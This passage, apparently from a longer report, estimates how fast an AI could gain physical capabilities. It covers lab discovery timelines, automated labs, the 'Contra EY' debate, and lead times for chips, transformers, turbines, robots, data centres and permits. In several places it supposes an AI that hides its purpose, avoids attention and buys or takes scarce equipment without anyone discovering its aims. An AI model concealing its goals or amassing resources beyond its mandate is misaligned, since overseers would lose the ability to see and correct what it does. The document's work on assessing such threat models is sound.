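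When Claude found the enzyme system, nobody knew what it did. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) notes that Anthropic has its own laboratory, so it could begin experiments without persuading anyone else to run them. Yet Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on 23 September, still described the function as unknown after an update on 28 October. Those 35 days are 40 times as long as the search, but they don't measure how long the experiments take, because Anthropic has not published how much laboratory time it spent on the question.

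The 21 hours may also exclude some of the thinking. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes small proteins designed to stick to five chosen targets. Many drugs work by sticking to a target in this way. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound their targets, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026). The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported a 19 percent success rate, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). Specialised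 models had already screened OpenAI's candidates, so the 287 that failed had looked promising on a computer.

A laboratory can test many designs at once, so a low success rate need not mean a long wait. If each design independently had a 10.9 percent chance of binding, testing about 26 designs in a single round would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a separate project in which Claude ran existing design programs and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound. At that 27 percent rate, about ten designs would be enough. If a project needs only one success, the higher rate would require 16 fewer tests but take just as long. In practice, the odds vary by target. Claude found no binder for one of its 15 measurable targets, and a sixteenth gave no usable results because the target protein clumped.

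The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a protein binder used to take experts months per target, while in one mode Claude worked for 48 hours. Suppose design took 90 days and testing takes 30. Cutting design to two days shortens the project from 120 days to 32, a 3.75-fold speed-up. Design then takes up only about 6 percent of the project, so speeding it up further saves at most two more days.

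A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's designs, rates Claude as at least an expert user of design tools but says AI cannot yet solve all diseases. Researchers still have to find out whether a binder works in cells, whether it harms animals and whether it helps patients. These steps mostly happen in that order, because a drug that hasn't been tested in animals is usually considered too dangerous to give to patients.

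Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of AI's recent discoveries have come from fields where checking an answer is relatively quick, such as mathematics. It also reports a chemistry task in which Claude turned a laboratory's raw measurements into finished results in 23 and 19 minutes. That removes a delay after the experiment, but someone still had to make the samples and run the instruments.

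### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots can do many more experiments per day than people can. Chemists at the University of Liverpool reported in 2020 that a mobile robot had done 688 experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst, a material that speeds up a reaction. The final mixture was six times as active as the one the robot started from. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, while a person with a 40-hour week is in the laboratory about a quarter of the time.

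But the robot prepared its samples in batches of 16, so over 688 experiments the software choosing the mixtures could learn from earlier results at most 43 times. This was still a big improvement on a chemist working by hand, but much of it came from running more experiments at once and stopping less often, since the reactions ran at their usual speed.

Better measurement can also produce more information from the same reaction. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. In the older method, the system waited up to an hour for each reaction to settle before recording a result. The new method keeps changing the mixture and takes a measurement every half-second, which produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. If the extra data help the software choose its next test better, the project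 may also need fewer rounds.

Running more experiments helps less if the results are unreliable. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 new target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and disputed that the materials were new, arguing that the automated analysis had misidentified several products. Checking the results took months longer than the experiments.

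### Would a new technology take decades?

*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI, however intelligent, would need 30 years or more to develop a radically new technology. "EY" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to design working molecular machines quickly. The post points out that famous examples of fast engineering all relied on decades of earlier work. Technologies with little earlier work to build on took much longer, because their inventors had to learn by trial and error. The post argues that an AI would also have to learn this way, and that it would depend on people to carry out its experiments until it had suitable robots.

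The history of mRNA medicine seems to fit this estimate. In 1990, scientists reported that mice injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines 30 years later. But Amodei cites mRNA vaccines as a promising idea that scientists failed to support for many years. Some of those 30 years were therefore queue time, which an AI that recognised the idea's value might have skipped. The 30 years are an upper limit on how long the experiments had to take, but *Contra EY* treats them as closer to a lower limit.

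Readers of the post suggested several ways an AI could do better. Some shorten a chain of experiments, while others only widen it, which means running more experiments at each step without reducing the number of steps.

| Reply | Effect on the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the experiment | Shortens it by removing steps | Rejecting weak alloys on a computer |
| Choose better experiments | Shortens it by needing fewer steps | Reaching a good drug in five rounds, not ten |
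| Work round the clock | Shortens the gaps between steps | Starting the next cell test at 3 a.m. |
| Run many experiments in parallel | Mostly widens it | Testing 300 proteins at once |

Simulation would save the most time if it were accurate enough. One reader argued that scientists already know the relevant laws of physics, and do experiments only because their software and computers aren't good enough to apply those laws to complicated systems. A future AI might improve both. Others replied that exact calculations can become exponentially harder as a system grows. This is a real obstacle, but an AI doesn't need to simulate everything. Another reader pointed out that it could avoid designs that depend on unpredictable behaviour and prepare alternatives in case a design fails.

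Detailed simulation can also be much slower than the process it replaces. A standard simulation of moving atoms advances about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) at each step, and each step depends on the previous one. Simulating one day in the life of a cell would take about 43 billion billion steps. At a million steps a second, roughly the speed that the fastest specialised machines reach for small systems, this would take more than a million years.

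Scientists get around this with models that leave out most atoms, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Because these shortcuts rely on earlier measurements, they would probably help least with the most novel parts of an AI's plan.

Choosing experiments better seems a more reliable way to save time. One reader noted that people who discover something by trial and error often realize afterwards that they could have worked it out in advance. In software, for example, most failures look avoidable in hindsight. Another reader replied that people still can't build large programs without many failed attempts. A more capable AI would probably avoid some of those failures, but we can't tell how many from hindsight alone.

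An AI can sometimes save time by running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence, but this takes many more experiments. Suppose a project has five steps, and each experiment has three possible results that call for different next steps. Working in sequence takes five experiments and five waits. Running every experiment that might be needed at once takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments, but only one wait. With ten possible results at each step, the total rises to 11,111. Running them all at once works only if the AI can list the possible results beforehand and doesn't need material from one experiment to start the next. For example, it could test many doses of a drug on separate dishes of cells at the same time, but to study the grandchildren of treated mice, it would have to wait for the mice to have offspring and for those offspring to breed.

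A laboratory that works around the clock gets at most about four times the hours of a 40-hour week, and a two-year rat study still takes two years. Secrecy could cancel some of these gains. One reader expected an AI to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated with it, but thought that having to hide its work might slow it considerably.

The replies suggest that 30 years is too long as a general minimum, especially for an AI with many willing laboratories. But they give little support for an estimate of days or weeks if a technology needs several rounds of new experiments. The AI might not have to start from scratch. Another reader expected people to have developed much of the necessary technology by the time such an AI existed. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because researchers had already spent three decades learning how to make mRNA work.

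## How long does it take to obtain chips, robots and power equipment?

Power companies that order a large transformer in 2026 usually wait more than two years for it, and those that order a large gas turbine may wait five. New computer chips take months. To get its own data centres, or machines to do physical work, an AI would have to buy such equipment or take it from someone else. Much of the delay is time spent waiting behind other orders. A buyer with enough money can often skip part of the queue, but mostly by pushing other buyers further back.

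### Chips

Factories make chips by building up circuits in layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, add or etch away material, strip off the film and inspect the result. Each layer must be finished before the next can be started, so extra machines can't shorten the sequence of steps.

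EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, cites estimates that each mask layer of a chip takes one to two days to process. Chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, which reached the market around 2018, were expected to need 80 to 85 layers. At a day and a half per layer, 80 layers take about 17 weeks. In 2021, the US Semiconductor Industry Association reported that processing a wafer involves up to 1,400 steps and takes 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Cutting up the finished wafers, packaging the chips and testing them can take another six weeks, for a total of up to 26 weeks.

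AI chips also need very fast memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor in the same package. Manufacturers make the memory and the processor on separate wafers, so both can be made at once, and only the slower one is on the critical path. In 2024, the market-research firm TrendForce estimated that the memory takes more than six months from blank wafer to finished stack. Without memory in stock, the processors would be finished first, and packaging would have to wait for the memory.

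These times assume that the factory starts at once, but an order may wait months before work on its wafer begins. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) notes that the typical wait for an order rose from about 12 weeks in late 2019 to 22 weeks in October 2021, during the pandemic shortage. Delivery can also be faster, because some manufacturers store finished wafers that they have not yet cut up. One of them told investors it could turn these into products in three weeks or less.

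That doesn't help if other customers have bought everything in advance. SK Hynix, the leading maker of memory for AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. A new customer would have had to wait at least 14 months, unless an existing customer gave up its share.

### Transformers and gas turbines

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it for users. A power station or data centre cannot connect to the grid without them. Manufacturers must design, test and certify each large transformer individually, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. Manufacturers also need copper for the windings and a special steel for the core, which only one mill in the United States makes, as Tuddenham reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*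 (2026).

Tuddenham puts the wait for transformers at more than two years, up from about six months four years earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine. Waits have not improved much since. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers.

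The main cause of the long waits is rising demand. Orders for power-station units nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, and factories did not keep up. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* describes manufacturers as cautious about investing because earlier booms ended in busts.

The shortage may get worse. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates that if demand grows quickly, the United States will be about 28.5 percent short of transformers, converters and similar equipment by 2030. Copper would run short first, from 2027. The estimate uses material supplies because manufacturers keep most factory data private, so it could be too optimistic if factory space runs out before copper does, or too pessimistic if transformer makers can outbid other copper users.

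Gas turbines, which drive the generators in many power stations, take longer still. By July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three biggest makers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its backlog was 116 gigawatts, made up of 53 in firm orders and 63 in reserved places in the queue. The company expected its output to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2026, 24 by 2028 and 30 by 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises steadily between those targets, GE Vernova will finish the 116 gigawatts in early 2031. The delivery date therefore depends on how many customers are ahead in the queue, and is a poor guide to how long one turbine takes to build.

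S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) describes five-year delivery times across the gas turbine industry. But in June, Siemens Energy said it was booked out only until its 2028 financial year, with places for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly, S&P Global reported. A buyer who compared suppliers might have saved about two years.

### Robots

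Robot makers mostly assemble parts that other companies make, so a small order need not take long, but a large one would soon exceed what the world produces. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, an order for 1,000 robots would take up all of the world's production for about 23 days, and an order for a million would take up about 62 years of it.

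Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every 6 months, and output of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mainly for inspection and security, every 10 months. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more. Doubling is easier from a few hundred robots than from a few hundred thousand, and most humanoids so far have gone to researchers and marketing departments because they can't do much useful work. Output of robotic arms, an older product, has been doubling only about every eight years, from a much larger base of 570,000 a year.

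To see what would limit faster growth, the study compares the parts in each robot with the world's supply of those parts. Most are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type is enough for about 500,000 humanoids.

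That is about 30 times current humanoid output, so reducers are not yet limiting humanoid production. The real limit is somewhat lower, because industrial robots and other machines need reducers too. It could fall to a third or less if most robots had complicated hands with many motorised joints. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. The study projects that reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. It estimates that very strong demand could raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

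Denain and Rivière also looked at what happened when wars suddenly increased demand for complicated goods. For each product, they compared how many times larger output became each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the figure after the shock by the figure before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
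| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

The study uses a multiplier of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. The multiplier applies to the growth rate, not to output. Quadruped production now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so a shock of this size would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1.

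Suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will have reached about 200,000 a year by then. Three years of wartime growth would bring it to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates based on factories and components are lower, partly because companies would spend much of 2028 building new factories:

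| Robot | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate at end of 2030, clearly or probably achievable | Yearly rate at end of 2030, more ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Exceeding 15 million humanoids would require unusual luck, especially with reducers. The study's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million. Drone production can increase fastest because it depends less on purpose-built factories. Ukraine, for example, started making drones in small workshops and reached millions a year.

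The projections assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. An AI in charge might be faster, for example by redesigning a robot to use fewer reducers or spotting a shortage of bearings months before a human manager would. But nearly all the component and factory estimates assume unlimited funding, so an AI that had to hide its purpose or raise funds first might be slower.

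### Separating queues from work

Chip factories keep unusually good records of what happens to each order. They divide the total time a wafer spends in the factory by its raw process time, which is how long it would take if it never had to wait. FabTime (2005), a company that sells scheduling software to chip factories, reports that many aim for a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, a wafer spends two-thirds of its time in the factory waiting.

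Newer measurements are similar or worse. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 22 batches that passed through a Seagate factory in the summer of 2025. The average batch took 23.4 days. Machines worked on it for less than five of those days, or 20.2 percent of the time. It spent 28.8 percent of the time in queues and the other 51 percent in other activities, including transport, loading, holds and repeating failed steps. This factory uses older, smaller wafers than those used for AI chips, so the shares may differ elsewhere. But a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times*, found that half the products in another chip factory spent more than 70 percent of their time waiting.

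This looks like terrible organisation, but most of it comes from keeping expensive machines busy. For a machine with no duplicate, FabTime estimates the ratio of total time to process time as

ratio = 1 + V × u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the time the machine is in use and V measures how irregularly work arrives and how much process times vary. If V is 1, a machine that is busy half the time has a ratio of 2. At 85 percent the ratio is 6.7, and at 95 percent it is 20. A factory could nearly eliminate its queues by starting fewer wafers, but then it would produce fewer chips with the same machines, some of which cost millions of dollars.

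A better planner can instead reduce V by improving maintenance and smoothing schedules. In this example, cutting V from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ratio at 85 percent use from 6.7 to 3.8 without reducing the factory's output. Tassel and colleagues trained an AI scheduler that finished orders substantially faster than the usual rules did, though only in a simulated factory. Gains in real factories may come in smaller steps, because the waits are spread over many machines. Rahman and colleagues calculate that halving the wait at the worst step would shorten the average batch's total time by 7.2 percent, and that improving the five worst steps would shorten it by about 19 percent.

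Nobody publishes such detailed records for transformers, but lead times from before the shortage give a rough idea. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at around 50 weeks in 2021. Building a transformer has presumably not become much slower since then, so about 78 of today's 128 weeks, or 61 percent, are extra time spent waiting for a factory slot or materials. The full share spent waiting is probably higher, since some of the original 50 weeks must also have been queue time.

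A shorter queue may reduce the wait less for the biggest transformers. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives their lead time as 24 to 30 months before the boom and three to five years now. The increase accounts for 17 to 60 percent of the current wait, depending on which ends of those ranges one compares.

| Item | Current or measured time | Estimated waiting share | Basis |
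|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer at a factory that meets the usual target | About 12 weeks | 67% | Target reported by FabTime |
| Wafer at the Seagate factory | 23.4 days | 80%, including transport and repeats | Factory records |
| Average power transformer | 128 weeks | At least 61% | Comparison with 2021 |
| Largest transformers | 3–5 years | At least 17–60% | Comparison with before the boom |

### Jumping the queue

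Chip factories already let some batches, called "hot lots", go first. FabTime reports that hot lots typically take 1.4 to 1.5 times their raw process time, about half the usual total. A few very urgent batches take only 1.15 times, because staff carry them from machine to machine and keep each machine idle until they arrive. If a wafer normally takes 12 weeks, including four weeks of processing, it would take about six weeks in a hot lot and less than five in a hand-carried one. These benchmarks are from 2005, but hot lots still save time by skipping the queue.

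A hot lot saves time by making other batches wait. FabTime calculates that when a machine is busy 85 percent of the time, other batches take at least about 9 percent longer if hot lots are a tenth of its work, and at least about 27 percent longer if they are a quarter. At a quarter, the urgent batches also start to delay each other. FabTime recommends no more than one or two hand-carried batches in a factory at once. An AI could benefit greatly from such treatment if it needed a few hundred special chips, but not if it needed a million, because its own orders would then be most of the queue.

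Buyers of power equipment can pay to move up the queue. Yury Dvorkin told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that utilities now have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed. A wealthy AI could do the same, or buy a place from a developer whose project has fallen through. Buying a place this way may cut years from the wait, but it can't shorten the time needed to build and test the equipment. It also leaves other buyers without equipment they were counting on, and a utility that loses its transformer is likely to ask who got it, which is a problem for an AI that wants to avoid attention.

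Ordering early is less conspicuous. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. An AI that could predict its needs that well would cut two years from the wait between deciding to act and receiving the turbines. But it would have to get the money and decide to order two years earlier, so ordering early helps only if the AI can prepare for a long time without anyone discovering its aims.

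Some ways to save time don't delay anyone else. Tuddenham describes proposals to standardise transformers so that one can replace another, to recycle materials from old units, and to use sensors that show how much more load existing transformers can safely take. A planner could also adapt its design to whatever transformer a supplier has in stock. But Yao and Dvorkin found that letting transformers carry more power when conditions allow would only partly relieve the shortage.

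Getting a part sooner saves time only if the project is waiting for it. Suppose a data centre needs chips that take 26 weeks and a transformer that takes 128. The chips would already arrive 102 weeks before the transformer, so paying for hot lots, which the chip factory processes first, would only mean storing them for longer. If the buyer then finds a used transformer that can arrive in 10 weeks, the chips become the last to arrive and the hot lots are worth paying for.

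### When one buyer needs a large share of supply

An AI that needs a single turbine or transformer only has to find one earlier place in the queue. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* puts world manufacturing capacity for gas turbines at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. A one-gigawatt order would take up less than 2 percent of that. A 100-gigawatt order would exceed the annual total and would have to wait for manufacturers to expand, however high the bid.

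Expanding production also involves steps that must happen in order. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* identifies turbine rotor forgings and the blades for the hottest part of the engine as severe constraints, so a bigger assembly hall would not be enough to expand output. GE Vernova plans to raise its output from 20 to 30 gigawatts over about four years, or only about 11 percent a year.

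Some of that slowness comes from financial caution. Manufacturers that remember previous busts don't want to build factories they may not need in 2035. A buyer could remove this worry by paying for the factories in advance, but there would still be a long wait. The US government spent enormous sums on synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when the military needed it urgently, and building the industry from almost nothing still took four years.

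## How long does it take to build data centres, power plants and factories?

A large AI data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, a big gas power plant two or three years, and a nuclear reactor most of a decade. These times exclude the months or years a developer may spend on permits and a grid connection before construction starts. A few companies have built much faster, but most of them reused an existing building, brought their own generators or had strong government support, and faster thinking provides none of those.

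### Which stages can overlap

The developer of a large project has to find a site, get permits and arrange a grid connection. Builders then put up the structure, installers fit the equipment, and engineers commission it, which means testing everything together before normal use.

Several of these stages can overlap. Once a developer has a site, it can apply for permits and a grid connection while engineers finish the design. It can also order transformers and turbines, which may take years to arrive. Large sites often open in phases, with chips running in one building while crews lay foundations for the next.

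Some stages of building a data centre can't start until others finish. The computers can't go in until the building has a roof, and engineers can't test the cooling until there is power to run it. Epoch AI, which tracks data centres using satellite images and permits, assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. In that time, installers fit out the interior, bring in the racks of chips and connect the network.

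Starting one stage before finishing another can also backfire. The data-centre company Nebius and its partner secured 400 megawatts of ship engines to power a New Jersey site but still had no air permit to run them by June 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A better planner might have foreseen the problem and picked another site.

### Typical construction times

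Data centres take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February 2026, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due to open that year showed no sign of construction. Even if builders had started that month, they would have finished in 2027 at the earliest.

The largest sites can take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity, although some of the dates behind those figures were forecasts. Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach a gigawatt in January 2026, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to do so in July. Cleanview found that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt in March. Epoch AI has since moved the expected opening of two Abilene buildings from July to November, according to its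 *Changelog* (2026).

US manufacturing projects that cost at least $10 million and finished in 2021 or 2022 took an average of 17.9 months to build, according to the Census Bureau, down slightly from 18.7 months four years earlier. Chip factories take somewhat longer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated in 2021 that those built over the previous three decades took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

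| Project | Typical time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centre | 12–18 months | Construction |
| One-gigawatt AI data centre | 1–3.6 years | Start of construction to one gigawatt |
| US factory costing at least $10 million | 18 months | Construction |
| Chip factory | 22 months | Start of construction to first production |
| Solar farm | 1–2 years | Construction |
| Large gas plant | 2–3 years | Construction |
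| Nuclear reactor | 9.6 years | Start of construction to grid connection |

Solar farms are quick to build because crews can install thousands of identical panels in many places at once. But a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid studies, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

The nuclear figure comes from WISE (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, and is the average for the seven reactors that started up in 2024. It is far above the physical minimum, since a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan went from first concrete to grid connection in 39 months in the 1990s. A permit doesn't guarantee a quick start. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, recently received the country's first construction permit for a small modular reactor but has not decided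 whether to build the reactor, according to DiGangi (2026), *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*.

Construction time also depends heavily on location. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The Census average is lower than their Western figure, perhaps because it includes many smaller projects and excludes the time needed to get a production line working.

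### Permits and environmental review

In the United States, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. The most thorough kind of study, an environmental impact statement, took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. Some of that time was spent waiting in queues, and some went to work that can't be rushed, such as surveying birds in the breeding season.

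A 2023 law set a two-year limit for environmental impact statements, which agencies can extend. In 2025, the White House withdrew the government-wide rules for environmental reviews, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover, and Congress let developers pay a fee to have a statement finished within a year. Few large projects have yet gone from application to opening under the new system, so it is too early to say how much time these changes save.

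Many data centres avoid federal review because they stand on private land and use no federal money. They mainly need state and local permits, and the waits for these vary widely. Cleanview reports that Texas approved a 360-megawatt gas plant for Stargate's Abilene site six days after the developer, Crusoe, applied. In New Mexico, the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline for another Stargate site, and a campaign for more public comment could delay that project by years. An AI planning a data centre would save far more time by choosing a good location than by filling in the forms faster.

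Public opposition may cancel out some of the reforms. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that US voters overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects and initiatives in the elections of 3 November 2026. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned further data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Queues for the grid

A developer who wants to connect a new power plant to the US grid has to apply to the grid operator. The operator's engineers simulate how the plant would affect the surrounding lines and work out which upgrades the connection would require. The developer then signs an agreement to pay its share of the upgrade costs.

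Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which compiles national figures on these queues, found that in 2025 the median time from application to agreement was well over three years, and the median time to operation was more than five. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent, according to the American Public Power Association's account of the laboratory's July 2026 report.

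Grid operators used to study projects one by one in the order they applied. If one dropped out, the operator might have to redo its calculations for those behind it. In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2023 required operators to study projects in groups and keep to firmer deadlines. According to S&P Global (2026), developers now have to pay deposits, show that their projects are ready, and pay penalties if they withdraw. California's queue has since halved, from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026.

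A shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean shorter waits. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, cut its queue by making hundreds of developers with old applications reapply and removing those who didn't. But waits also seem to be falling. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Most of the 2026 group had joined the queue before Order 2023 existed, so the order can explain only part of the improvement. The evidence is stronger that the order makes weak projects leave sooner. Projects that withdrew in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025.

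Several grid operators have also introduced fast tracks for plants that the grid urgently needs, and many are using AI to speed up their studies. Faster thinking can shorten the simulations in these studies, but the grid operator has to run them, so a developer's AI could submit a flawless application and still have to wait for the operator's engineers. With enough money, the AI might instead buy a project that already has a connection agreement. More than a quarter of the capacity in the queues, 536 gigawatts, had at least a draft agreement.

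Data centres use power instead of supplying it, so they apply to their local utility for a grid connection. Cleanview reports that the wait in northern Virginia, home to many data centres, grew from two years to as much as seven.

### Why the fastest projects were fast

Five projects show how quickly companies can build when conditions are unusually good.

| Project | Time | Comparison | Main advantages |
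|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus data centre | 122 days | About 150 days from finished roof to operation | Empty factory, quick local approval |
| First 200 megawatts of Colossus 2 | 6 months | About 15 months for rivals | Existing site, its own gas turbines |
| First two buildings at Abilene | 12 months | Over 15 months for the next two | Thousands of workers, day and night |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 8 months | 10–12 months in China | State support, familiar design |
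| Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky | 8–10 months | Over 2 years for a new Western factory | Existing plant |

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in a vacant Electrolux factory in Memphis. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says that this took 122 days and that systems of that size can take years. Since xAI didn't have to construct the building, a fairer comparison is Epoch AI's figure of 150 days for fitting out a finished building. By that standard, xAI saved 28 days, or about a fifth.

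Good planning probably accounts for part of that fifth. Training began only 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, which would have been hard without careful preparation. Local officials also helped by agreeing to the project with what Fortune (2024) describes as "extreme haste".

Its successor, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in six months, while rivals took about 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that Mississippi let the company run them for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil-rights group, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly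 on national security grounds.

On 29 November 2026, Musk announced a grid connection of almost a gigawatt for Colossus 2. SpaceXAI, as the company is now known, was to build the lines and transformers itself, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Two days after the announcement, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the power was flowing. If construction began in early 2025, as Epoch AI's dates imply, the connection came about 22 months later. The turbines let the data centre open more than a year before the grid connection.

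The turbines also attracted attention. Gaffney describes a constant drone audible in nearby homes, and state regulators counted 69 turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. An AI trying to hide what it was building would find it hard to use the same method.

At Abilene, Crusoe started on empty land, and thousands of people working around the clock finished the first two buildings in 12 months. The next two, begun in March 2025, were still not running in June 2026. If better planning had been the main reason for the early speed, the later buildings should have gone up at least as quickly, since Crusoe had already done it once. Cleanview also found that Crusoe's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including their gas plants, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for an empty building connected to the grid.

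*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the well-known figure that Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build. Denain and Rivière count eight months from breaking ground to the first trial cars. Both figures may describe the same period, since 168 working days, at five a week, is almost eight months. Tesla had land and support from the city government, and loans from Chinese state banks. It was also building a car it already made in California, so it could correct earlier mistakes in the production line. Of these advantages, the last would be the easiest for a better planner to reproduce.

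Converting Ford's Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles took as long as building Tesla's new factory, or slightly longer, even though Ford already had the building. Installing and testing machines evidently takes up much of the time in a fast factory project. Reusing a plant saves far more time in the West, where building a new one takes over two years.

### Concrete and crowded sites

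Waiting for concrete to harden delays construction less than its 28-day strength test suggests. Concrete usually reaches about two-thirds of its 28-day strength in a week, and builders can often remove the moulds and continue before then. A tall concrete building may rise by about a storey a week, so curing can add months to a tower's construction. But most data centres and factories have only a few floors, and their builders can use steel frames or concrete parts that have hardened elsewhere. Meta has avoided much of the construction work by putting some of its chips in large tents in Ohio.

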